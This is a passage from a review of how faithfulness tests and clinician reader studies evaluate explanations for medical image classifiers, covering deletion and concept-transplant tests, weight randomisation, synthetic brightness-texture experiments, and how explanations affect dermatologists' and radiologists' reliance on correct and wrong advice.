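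The choice of replacement has a much larger effect on the comparison with random deletion. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random order by 0.18. With black patches, no method differs from it by more than 0.01, so a researcher who used only black patches might conclude that all five heatmaps are worthless. The network has never encountered this intensity, so a few black patches probably disrupt it wherever they are. All the scores in the black column are close to 1/3, which would be the network's average confidence in the correct class over the three classes if the patches made it give the same three probabilities for every scan.

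A large drop can therefore come from an unnatural image rather than from the loss of important evidence. Attention masking avoids artificial intensities, but it works only for transformers, and a scan with missing patches is still unusual. The network in this study was also only 57% accurate, and the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

The maps being compared also have to be of the same kind. The other two of the seven methods produce one map for all classes. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the classes to match, its deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the score for random deletion. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from having a separate map for each class.

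### Masking retinal photographs

Deleting regions can also test whether a concept score depends on the structure it names. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues did this in *ConceptSMILE* (2026) with 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four public collections. They divided each photograph into about seven regions and made 50 versions with different combinations of regions blacked out. MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model each scored every version for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye). Neither system diagnosed a disease, so the study can show whether a "vessel" score depends on vessels, but not whether any diagnosis does.

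The measure of faithfulness is the correlation between how much of a concept's area was masked and how much the concept's score changed. For the vision-language model, the correlation for vessels was between 0.58 and 0.71 and statistically significant in all four collections. Its correlations for lesions and the optic disc were between 0.17 and 0.45, and none was significant. For MedSAM, only 3 of 12 correlations were significant, two of them for lesions.

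The high correlation for vessels may arise simply because the score falls as more of the photograph is blacked out. Vessels run through most of the retina, so masking more of them usually means a larger black area. Comparing versions with equally large black areas would show whether the vessels themselves matter.

Two measures of reliability conflict in MedSAM's results for lesions. In one collection, the correlation was 0.62 (p = 0.004). But when the researchers checked whether the regions credited with the lesion score contained lesions, the AUC was 0.22, compared with 0.5 for random credit, so the credited regions were mostly the wrong ones. The paper's corresponding figures for the vision-language model are hard to use because several match results for a different measure to four decimal places.

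Mollapour and colleagues also fitted a surrogate to predict how each score would respond to masking. Its R² averaged 0.85 for MedSAM and 0.51 for the vision-language model. A high R² means the scores are predictable, but they may still not measure what their names suggest. For example, a vessel score that depended only on the amount of black would be very predictable.

In another check, they added an irrelevant date or hospital logo to the photographs and measured the overlap between the old and new explanations, where 1 means identical. For MedSAM's vessel concept, the overlap was 0.66–0.72 with the date and only 0.25–0.43 with the logo. Such instability is a useful warning, but it doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, because a faithful explanation should change if the logo changes the classifier's score.

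### Deleting a concept from the activations

To remove one concept at a time instead of everything in a region, researchers can work on the network's activations. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, call their version language-anchored decomposition. It has four steps:

1. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "irregular shape".
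2. CLIP scores how well each phrase fits each position in the image. To direct CLIP to a position, the program draws a small red circle there.
3. The program keeps these scores fixed and finds one vector of activations per phrase, so that the scores multiplied by the vectors add up as closely as possible to the network's own activations.
4. For a new image, the program keeps the vectors and calculates new scores from the network's activations.

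At each position i, the activations a(i) are then approximately

a(i) ≈ Σₖ sₖ(i) wₖ

where wₖ is the vector for phrase k and sₖ(i) is its score at that position. Suppose the activations are (5, 3), and the vectors for two phrases are (2, 0) and (1, 3). The scores are then 2 and 1, because 2 × (2, 0) + 1 × (1, 3) = (5, 3). Deleting the first concept leaves (1, 3), which the rest of the network processes as usual.

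The researchers delete the concepts in order of importance and measure how much the prediction deteriorates. They also start with no concepts and insert the most important ones first. A higher score is better on both tests. FACE is an earlier method whose concepts have no names.

| Method and images | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Language-anchored, ImageNet | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| The same with learned instead of fixed scores, ImageNet | 0.942 | 0.507 |
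| FACE, ImageNet | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| Language-anchored, retinal photographs | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| Language-anchored, dermatoscope images | 0.980 | 0.418 |
| Language-anchored, ImageNet with a vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Deletion scores separate the cases much better than insertion scores, which hardly differ. The insertion scores may be so close because the method fits separate vectors for each class. Vectors fitted only to melanomas can produce almost only melanoma-like activations, so inserting a few of them restores the prediction even if they are the wrong ones.

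The deletion score for the dermatoscope images was less than half the score for the retina images. The concepts lay mostly on the border of the lesion and the skin around it. For moles, "irregular shape" and "skin irregularity" formed a ring around the pigmented centre, which stayed inactive. Akash and colleagues conclude that deleting these concepts left the texture inside the lesion intact, and that the network could still base its prediction on that texture.

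The small drop in score after deleting the border doesn't prove that the network ignores the border, though that is a plausible reading. The network might use both the border and the interior texture, with either one nearly enough for the prediction. Deleting the texture alone would distinguish these two cases, because the score should fall sharply only if the border can't make up for the loss. The study did not run this test.

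The transformer scored 0.02 because the researchers deleted concepts from the patches near the end of the network. This network bases its prediction on a separate list of activations, which gathers information from all the patches as they pass through the layers. By the time the concepts were deleted, the list already contained most of that information. The researchers acknowledge that the score isn't comparable with the others.

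### Whether the names are right

Deletion scores evaluate the concept vectors as a set of directions, without testing whether the concepts' names are accurate. If someone swapped the labels "bright exudate flecks" and "vascular dilation" after the calculation, every number in the table would stay the same.

Akash and colleagues argue that language is essential to their method, because the deletion score on ImageNet falls from 0.902 to 0.507 when the program learns the scores in the third step instead of taking them from CLIP. This drop shows that CLIP's maps help the method, but not that the phrases are correct. FACE reaches 0.939 on the same network without any phrases. A stronger control would use maps for unrelated words, as De Santis and colleagues did with their random concept names.

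The percentages printed next to the names can also mislead. They measure how much each concept contributes to reconstructing the activations, and the formula leaves out the weights that turn activations into a class score. A concept could therefore account for 40% of the activations and have no effect on the prediction.

A vector's accuracy at identifying a concept is also poor evidence that the vector is correctly named. *Probing the Probes* (2025) took a linear classifier that recognised horses from a network's activations and collected images it had mistaken for horses. A second classifier based on these mistakes was about as accurate as the first on the same test images. A vector can therefore identify horses accurately by capturing whatever they have in common with the mistaken images.

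It is more informative to look at the images that activate a vector most, and then alter the feature they share. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, a vector labelled "Purpura/Petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) responded most to blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. When the researchers drew ink-like dots on images of plain skin, the model's malignancy score rose in three of the four settings tested. The concept did affect the model's predictions, but its label was wrong.

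### Transplanting concepts between faces

Transplantation replaces the concept values of one image with those of another, so the result still contains a full set of concepts. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, tested this on a network that detects deepfakes, which are manipulated images of faces. They divided the activations in one layer into a neutral part b and 16 concept vectors sₖ with amounts uₖ:

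activations = b + Σₖ uₖ sₖ

The neutral part describes a face for which every concept is exactly on the threshold between present and absent. To transplant the concepts, the researchers combined the neutral part of a source image with the amounts from a target image:

new activations = b(source) + Σₖ uₖ(target) sₖ

If the concepts contain the information the network uses, its prediction should now match the one it made for the target. The two predictions matched in 87.34% of cases.

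The result is hard to judge without a baseline. About 78% of the test images were fake, so two images drawn at random would have the same label about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), even without a transplant. A procedure that turned every source into a "fake" would match about 78% of the targets. Vanian and colleagues do not report how many of their pairs had different predictions to begin with. The agreement among those pairs alone would be more useful.

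In a second experiment, the researchers corrected the predictions for 99.8% of misclassified images by changing the images' concepts. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because there are only two classes and the researchers chose which concepts to strengthen or suppress knowing which class they wanted. Large enough changes in many other directions might also change the prediction. Repeating the experiment with random directions and steps of the same size would show how much of the success is due to the concepts.

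The transplant replaced all 16 concepts at once, so the agreement applies only to the set as a whole. To test a single property in a skin-lesion network, a researcher could transplant only the brightness value from a dark lesion to a light one and measure the change in the score. The new combination of values might not occur in any real lesion, so unnatural inputs are as much a concern here as in deletion.

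Transplantation doesn't test whether the concepts' names are accurate either. The researchers named their concepts afterwards, according to which part of the face they overlapped, which class they favoured and how the most typical images looked. One of them, "fake-background", was present in 52% of the real test images and in 47–52% of each type of fake, and it had a negligible effect on the prediction, so these figures don't justify the word "fake". Another concept strongly favoured "real", with a score of 0.98 for the network's sensitivity to it, but it was not present in any image. Even the better names, such as "fake-mouth", give only a location and a class, not whether the mouth was blurred, discoloured or distorted.

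### Randomising the weights or the labels

The best-known test of explanations checks whether they depend on the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this by replacing a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. Grad-CAM passed this test, but several other heatmap methods failed it. A second test compared the heatmaps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them.

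Plain gradients passed both tests, and Grad-CAM also passed the second. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. Some of these maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which has no training. For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. As they randomised the layers, the correlation between the old and new values, including their signs, fell to zero almost immediately. Visual inspection would have missed this change because the bird in the picture was still recognisable after they had randomised several layers.

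The test's outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. In a picture with a single object, even a good method may highlight that object for both networks, because they have little else to respond to.

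Researchers could apply the same test to explanations by image properties. Suppose the explanation is that a lesion's dark colour raised the melanoma score by 0.20. Random filters also respond to brightness, so a faithful explanation of a random network may mention colour. But across many random networks, darkness should raise the score about as often as it lowers it. If dark colour raises the score in every explanation, the explanations come from the photograph or from medical knowledge, not from the network. Sentences written by a language model given only the image and the diagnosis would fail this test.

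Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the learned weights. If a method named brightness whenever the network used texture, and texture whenever it used brightness, its explanations would change with the network but always be wrong.

### A test with light and dark discs

Artificial images make it possible to check whether an explanation is correct. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe an earlier collection of such images, FunnyBirds, in which a program draws birds from parts such as beaks and wings. The program can redraw the same bird without its wings, which avoids filling a hole in the image with an artificial patch that could confuse the network.

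A similar test could determine whether an explanation method can tell brightness from texture:

1. Draw grey images that each contain one disc. Choose its size, its position and the background intensity at random. If the background were always the same, the network could use the contrast at the edge of the disc instead of the disc's brightness.
2. Give each disc a mean intensity of 60–120 or 140–200. The label is "dark" for the first range and "light" for the second, and depends on nothing else.
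3. Cover each disc with stripes that alternate between 20 above and 20 below its mean. The stripes are either one pixel wide (fine) or four pixels wide (broad). Adjust the pixels so that both textures have the same mean and variance.
4. Let the texture match the label in a set share of the training images, with fine stripes on light discs and broad stripes on dark ones. Use rates of 50%, 80% and 95%.
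5. Train several networks at each rate, with different random starting weights.
6. Draw each test disc in all four combinations of brightness and texture, leave everything else unchanged, and run the networks on all four versions.

The last step is necessary because the rule for the labels is a fact about the data. At a rate of 95%, a network could learn to use texture and still be right 95% of the time. The four versions show what each network does. With s as the score for "light", the two effects are:

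brightness effect = average of s(light disc) − s(dark disc), with the same texture

texture effect = average of s(fine stripes) − s(broad stripes), with the same brightness

These measured effects are the reference for judging an explanation. A rate of 100% would be less suitable because the training images would then lack two of the four combinations, and the networks might respond to those unpredictably.

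Suppose a network uses only brightness and gives every light disc a score of 0.9 and every dark disc a score of 0.1. The table shows its two effects, along with the difference between the average scores of fine and broad discs in images with the same matching rate as the training set:

| Texture matches label | Brightness effect | Texture effect | Fine minus broad discs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
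| 50% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.72 |

A faithful explanation should follow the network's measured effects, whatever the matching rate. For this network, the method must give texture no credit at every matching rate, and its result for brightness must stay the same. If another network's texture effect rises from 0 to 0.3 as the matching rate increases, the credit for texture must rise too.

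Several methods could fail this test. Any method that relies on correlation, such as matching activations with texture measures or fitting a surrogate to texture alone, would give results like those in the last column. A concept vector for fine stripes could also point towards brightness if most of the striped examples are light, and the texture score in a concept bottleneck model could carry information about brightness. A language model might mention the stripes just because they are visible. The test could not assess a heatmap, because both properties cover the same pixels.

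The test also needs networks with the roles reversed, where texture determines the label and brightness accompanies it. Otherwise, a method that always output "brightness" would score perfectly.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) reports a similar experiment with red and green bars. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. When colour was unrelated to direction, TCAV correctly gave colour no importance. When colour and direction were strongly correlated, changing the colour still had no effect on the network's predictions, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible value.

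*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses fixed matching rates with somewhat more realistic images. It places items of clothing on photographs and adds a cue (a coloured patch, a typical background or a tint) that matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of cases. One set of test images has the same matching rate as the training images, and another has random cues. One could run the same check on the discs. If a network is as accurate when the texture matches the class in 50% of cases as when it matches in 95%, it probably doesn't need the texture.

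*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* ran such a test with eight pairs of artificial properties, including red versus green rectangles and striped versus solid ones. Its scores correlated strongly with the measured effects of changing the properties, although the method had difficulty with position in the image. The concept names were less reliable than the scores. For striped versus solid rectangles, the expected names were not significant, and the concepts that worked were "bars" and "cube".

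High accuracy on the task cannot replace this kind of test. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examined models that had learned their concepts from automatic labels, and compared their concept scores with the true ones on the artificial Elements images. Models could be accurate even when their concepts were not faithful. Two causes of unfaithful concepts were differences between the concept images and the task images, and systematic errors in the automatic labels.

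A method that fails on discs is unlikely to be trustworthy on skin lesions, where far more properties occur together. Success on discs is less informative, because nobody can check the method on a real lesion by redrawing it with a different texture and everything else unchanged.

### The claim each test can support

| Test | Claim that a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
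| Deleting a region | The prediction depended on something in that region | Which property mattered, and whether the altered image was too unnatural |
| Deleting a concept from the activations | The prediction depended on that direction in the activations | Whether the name is right and, after a small drop, whether another cue took over |
| Transplanting all concept values | Together, the concepts carry much of the information behind the prediction | Which concept mattered, and whether the names are right |
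| Randomising the weights | The explanation depends on what the network learned | Whether the explanation is correct |
| Randomising the labels | The explanation depends on how images and labels are related in the training data | Whether the explanation is correct |
| Training on artificial images | The method can identify the deciding property when another one accompanies it | Whether it also works on real images |

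## What these explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Even a faithful explanation is useful to a dermatologist only if it helps her decide when to follow the classifier. Researchers test this in reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose images with different kinds of help. For a long time, such studies were rare. Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design*, reviewed 68 papers on transparent systems for medical images and found only 3 that had evaluated the system with its intended users. Text explanations are also less common than visual ones. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable skin-cancer classifiers, of which 17 used images as explanations and 8 used text in terms familiar to dermatologists.

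### Accuracy, confidence, trust and reliance

Diagnostic accuracy is the share of diagnoses that are correct. Confidence is how sure clinicians are of their own diagnosis, and trust is how much they believe the classifier. Researchers usually ask clinicians to rate both on a scale, such as 1 to 10. Appropriate reliance means following the classifier when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires both the share of correct advice that clinicians follow and the share of wrong advice they follow.

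Suppose a classifier labels 100 lesions as melanomas or moles and is right about 80 of them. Dermatologists diagnose the lesions with its advice, either alone or with an explanation. These are invented results:

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Correct diagnoses | 76 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
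| Mean confidence | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Mean trust | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The explanations raised the dermatologists' trust and confidence but left their accuracy unchanged, because they followed correct advice in four more cases and wrong advice in four more. Patients may still be worse off if the new errors are missed melanomas and the new correct decisions only spare people the unnecessary removal of a mole.

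The net effect depends on how often the classifier is right. If p is the share of correct advice, then

change in accuracy = p × Δc − (1 − p) × Δw

Here Δc is the increase in the share of correct advice that clinicians follow, and Δw is the corresponding increase for wrong advice. In the example, Δc is 5 percentage points and Δw is 20, so the change in accuracy is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. If the classifier were right about only 60% of lesions at another hospital, and the dermatologists there reacted the same way, the explanations would lower their accuracy by 5 points. If the classifier were right 95% of the time, the explanations would raise it by almost 4 points.

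Many studies measure how often clinicians agree with the classifier, which is not quite the same as how often they follow it. A dermatologist who would have mistaken a mole for a melanoma anyway will agree with a classifier that makes the same mistake, without having been misled by it. Rates of agreement with wrong advice therefore overstate how often the advice caused the error, although a difference in these rates between two kinds of help can still be informative. Recording each diagnosis before and after the clinician sees the advice would separate the errors it caused from those the clinician would have made anyway.

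### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a reader study of explanations that name colours and patterns. The 116 participants diagnosed dermatoscope images of melanomas and moles in three phases: without help, with the classifier's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation listed characteristics such as "grey patterns" or "only one pattern and only one colour" and outlined where the classifier had found them. The researchers chose outlines because the dermatologists they consulted had objected that heatmaps covered the lesion.

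| | No help | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the classifier | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the classifier was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Mean confidence | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Mean trust | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles. The means for confidence and trust combine the paper's separate figures for high-certainty and low-certainty predictions.

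Seeing the classifier's diagnosis alone raised clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Overall agreement with the classifier rose by 2.4 points, which was statistically significant. Agreement with wrong advice rose by 4.8 points, but the confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9. The study therefore does not establish that the explanations led clinicians to accept more wrong advice, but there is no sign that they helped clinicians reject it.

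The paper does not separately report agreement with correct advice. By a rough calculation, it rose from about 80% to 82%, assuming the classifier was right on about 81% of the images, as it was on its test set. This estimated rise is smaller than the rise for wrong advice, as in the invented example. If clinicians reacted the same way to a classifier that was right less than about 72% of the time, the small gain in accuracy would disappear. The figure for wrong advice is so uncertain that these estimates only justify a larger study.

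The paper reports that trust rose by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%, but the mean of each rose by only about 3.5%. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image. Such averages exaggerate increases because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100%, while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only −50%. Participants also saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed with the classifier's help, so familiarity may account for part of the change.

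In the third phase, participants could see how certain the classifier was, but their mean trust was almost the same for predictions of high certainty (6.95) and low certainty (6.96). For melanomas, trust was somewhat higher when the listed characteristics matched those the participant had chosen in the first phase (correlation 0.23), which suggests that plausibility influenced trust. But experts differ in what they find plausible. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the average overlap between two clinicians was 0.28, about the same as between a clinician and the classifier (0.27).

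*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with a more accurate classifier. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the classifier's diagnosis and then with the explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or about one additional correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, declined for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

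The researchers suggest several reasons why accuracy rose significantly this time. Participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for each image, and they saw only the characteristic the classifier was most certain about instead of the full list. A second look at the same images could also have helped, since participants again saw the explanations last. The researchers consider this unlikely because radiology studies have found that doctors remember few of the images they see. However, a second look can help even someone who does not remember the first.

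The dermatologists could have become more accurate by copying the classifier more often, without getting better at recognising its errors. The classifier's balanced accuracy on its main test set was 86.5%, higher than the dermatologists' in either phase. If it did equally well on the study images, copying it more often would have been enough to improve their results. In the 753 cases with eye-tracking data, the number in which they agreed with the classifier rose from 644 to 658.

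The eye-tracking data suggest that dermatologists spent more effort on disagreements. With the classifier's diagnosis alone, their eyes paused an average of 14.2 times when they agreed with it and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. The increase with explanations is hard to interpret because an explanation gives people more to look at. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking can't show why someone looked at something.

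### A deliberately biased model

A stricter test is to show clinicians a model that is wrong in a systematic way. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without help, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half of the participants also saw explanations.

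Without help, accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study of heatmap explanations. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density, which is common at that age. Clinicians could have taken this as a warning, but their accuracy with the biased models remained far below the baseline. Because the explanations were heatmaps, the study bears only indirectly on explanations by image properties.

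The heatmaps reduced the loss of accuracy by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have prevented more than half of the harm or added to it. Even with heatmaps, clinicians did clearly worse with the biased models than with no model.

A sentence such as "Low bone density raised the pneumonia score" might have worked better than a heatmap here, because it names the property that affected the prediction. Most clinicians would know that low bone density is not a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a sentence, and clinicians might still have deferred to the prediction.

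Other studies of heatmaps also found that most of the benefit came from the model's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

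In another study in the review, 118 participants understood counterfactual images better than explanations from LIME and LRP, two methods that highlight regions. They also trusted the counterfactual images more and were more satisfied with them. This is encouraging for explanations by image properties because a counterfactual image can show a change in brightness or texture. However, the participants were not medical experts, and none of these three outcomes measures whether people reject wrong advice. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

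### Written reasons for wrong diagnoses

Reader studies have also begun to test written explanations alongside wrong diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group had no help, and the others received text from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

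| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy from control | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the top diagnosis | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The last column gives ranges because some wrong diagnoses came with correct reasons. The lower figures are for these cases, and the higher figures are for cases where the reasons were also wrong. For the list, the last column refers to the top diagnosis.

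Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct GPT-4's errors. But radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with detailed reasoning as with little or none, which doesn't support this conclusion well. Some of the higher accuracy with step-by-step reasoning may instead come from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis.

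The researchers tried to account for this in two ways. In a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis, and the difference was no longer significant. But this also removed the cases in which the format could have made the greatest difference.

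The result for the list is surprising, because doctors normally consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Ranking the diagnoses may have made the first one look as if it had already been weighed against the others. The cases may also explain the result, because GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases in the list format, compared with five and four in the other two formats, and some wrong diagnoses are more convincing than others.

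These texts explain a language model's own diagnosis, not the output of an image classifier, and they may not describe what produced that diagnosis. The study is still relevant because a sentence about texture is closer in form to a written reason than to a heatmap. It suggests that the format of an explanation can matter and that readable reasons do not reliably protect against wrong advice.

Studies that include only correct advice can't test whether explanations improve clinicians' judgement. A participant who copies the advice without thinking gets every case right, so any explanation that encourages copying will appear to improve judgement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limitation of its pilot study.

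*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes ten cases in which clinicians received a recommended insulin dose with a faulty explanation. The researchers had shuffled the factors and their contributions without telling the clinicians. A study of skin lesions could use a similar control, replacing "uneven colour raised the score" with a false statement about the border, for both correct and wrong diagnoses. If clinicians trusted and followed the advice equally often with true and false explanations, the effect would come from having an explanation rather than from its content.

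### How a readable sentence can mislead

Clinicians can mistake a correct description of the image for the system's reason for its diagnosis. In the earlier of the two melanoma systems, the diagnosis followed from the characteristics that the classifier detected. To improve accuracy, Chanda and colleagues gave the later system separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics. The two outputs share most of the network, but the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the characteristics. If the system displays "melanoma" and "grey patterns", a dermatologist can find grey in the lesion and conclude that she has checked the system's reasoning, when she has only checked that the lesion contains grey.

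The earlier paper warned of this confirmation bias with heatmaps. When an explanation names the property, clinicians don't have to guess which sign it refers to, but this makes the explanation more trustworthy only if the name comes from the calculation that produced the diagnosis.

An explanation can be accurate but leave out the most important cause. Suppose removing the uneven colour from a lesion lowers the melanoma score by 0.10, and removing a ruler at the edge of the picture lowers it by 0.40. An explanation that mentions only the colour is misleading. Both melanoma systems take their characteristics from a list of dermatological terms, so neither could name a ruler even if it affected the diagnosis. Showing only the characteristic with the highest certainty can also leave out causes, because a characteristic can be detected with high certainty and still have little influence on the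 diagnosis.

Clinical vocabulary can also hide an effect of the equipment. Audits have found classifiers that respond to a pink tint or to the darkness of an X-ray. A program that uses medical terms might call the tint "erythema" (reddened skin) and the dark X-ray "hyperinflation" (overfilled lungs, which look darker than usual). A doctor would then have no reason to suspect the lamp or the exposure. A literal description, such as "the whole image is pinker than average", would leave the cause open.

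A familiar term may stand for an unfamiliar measurement or labelling habit. In the earlier melanoma study, the most common explanation for moles was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. One dermatologist who annotated the training images had given most of the moles this label, so the classifier had partly learned that person's habit. Many participants disagreed with the label, which gave them a chance to notice the problem. A term such as "homogeneous" would be less likely to arouse suspicion. Radiologists use it to mean that a region looks even, but in a program it may refer to a co-occurrence formula whose value also changes with brightness.

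Clinicians may also mistake a statement about the classifier for one about the disease. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that they may wrongly assume causality when an explanation reports only a correlation. For example, "Low bone density raised the pneumonia score" is a causal statement about the model. It does not mean that low bone density causes pneumonia or that treating it would prevent the disease.

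### Validation and explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations cannot show that an individual decision is correct, and that classifiers should be judged by validation instead. Validation means measuring a classifier's accuracy on patients it was not trained on, including patients at other hospitals. Chen and colleagues compare this position to how regulators evaluate drugs and medical tests. A doctor can prescribe a drug whose mechanism is partly unknown if trials have established its benefits and risks.

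*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that a plausible but unfaithful explanation looks the same as a faithful one. A doctor at the bedside therefore cannot tell them apart, and the unfaithful one may reassure her most when the classifier has made a convincing mistake.

The reader studies partly support this argument. The heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' study did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, and the melanoma explanations did not reduce agreement with wrong advice. *To explain or not to explain?* also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. But these results concern particular explanations and do not show that every kind would fail. The melanoma studies, for example, did not test properties whose effect on the score had been measured by altering the image.

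Clinicians often want explanations. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which combines findings from interview studies and similar research, reports that people consider explanations crucial, particularly when the system disagrees with the clinician. Some clinicians objected that doctors can't always explain their own diagnoses either. Clinicians' interest is a good reason to study explanations, but it doesn't show that explanations improve decisions.

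Validation similarly leaves a doctor uncertain about individual patients. If a classifier is right about 90% of patients, she can expect one error in ten, but she doesn't know whether the classifier is wrong about the current patient. Overall accuracy can also hide a shortcut. A network that detects collapsed lungs from the chest drains used to treat them may do well at several hospitals if most patients with collapsed lungs there already have drains. Testing it separately on patients without drains would reveal the problem, but someone first has to suspect that the network relies on drains.

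The best reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that explanations can raise that suspicion. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from patients' records. Examining the model revealed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of death. The model was accurate on the original records, but its predictions could fail if the pattern of visits changed. The paper also cites an analysis of COVID-19 classifiers for X-rays, and the audits of skin-lesion classifiers are further examples from imaging.

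Auditors can use explanations more safely than doctors who have to make a decision. They can examine hundreds of images, alter the suspected property and run the classifier again. A wrong explanation wastes some of their time but doesn't cause a patient to be misdiagnosed.

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* describes an audit that compares the main contributors to correct alarms, false alarms, correct all-clears and false all-clears. Suppose brightness is a main contributor in 60 of 100 false pneumonia alarms but in only 15 of 100 correct ones. The auditor could then check whether the false alarms came from one X-ray machine and darken the images to see if the alarms disappear. According to the checklist, correct and incorrect predictions can share the same contributors, so similar figures in both groups would not rule out a fault.

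The earlier melanoma study's team agrees in its reply that validation is important, but argues that doctors also need explanations to develop justified trust and improve their diagnoses. The team's results only partly support this. Trust increased slightly, but it did not differ between certain and uncertain predictions, and accuracy did not improve significantly. The later study found better accuracy but did not show whether the dermatologists had become better at judging the classifier's advice.

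Chen and colleagues see no need to choose between validation and transparency, because the two are compatible. They also argue that how well the clinician and the system perform together matters more to patients than how well the system performs alone. Hospitals could therefore validate explanations as they do predictions, by comparing clinicians' decisions with and without the explanations and reporting the results separately for cases where the system's advice is correct and cases where it is wrong.

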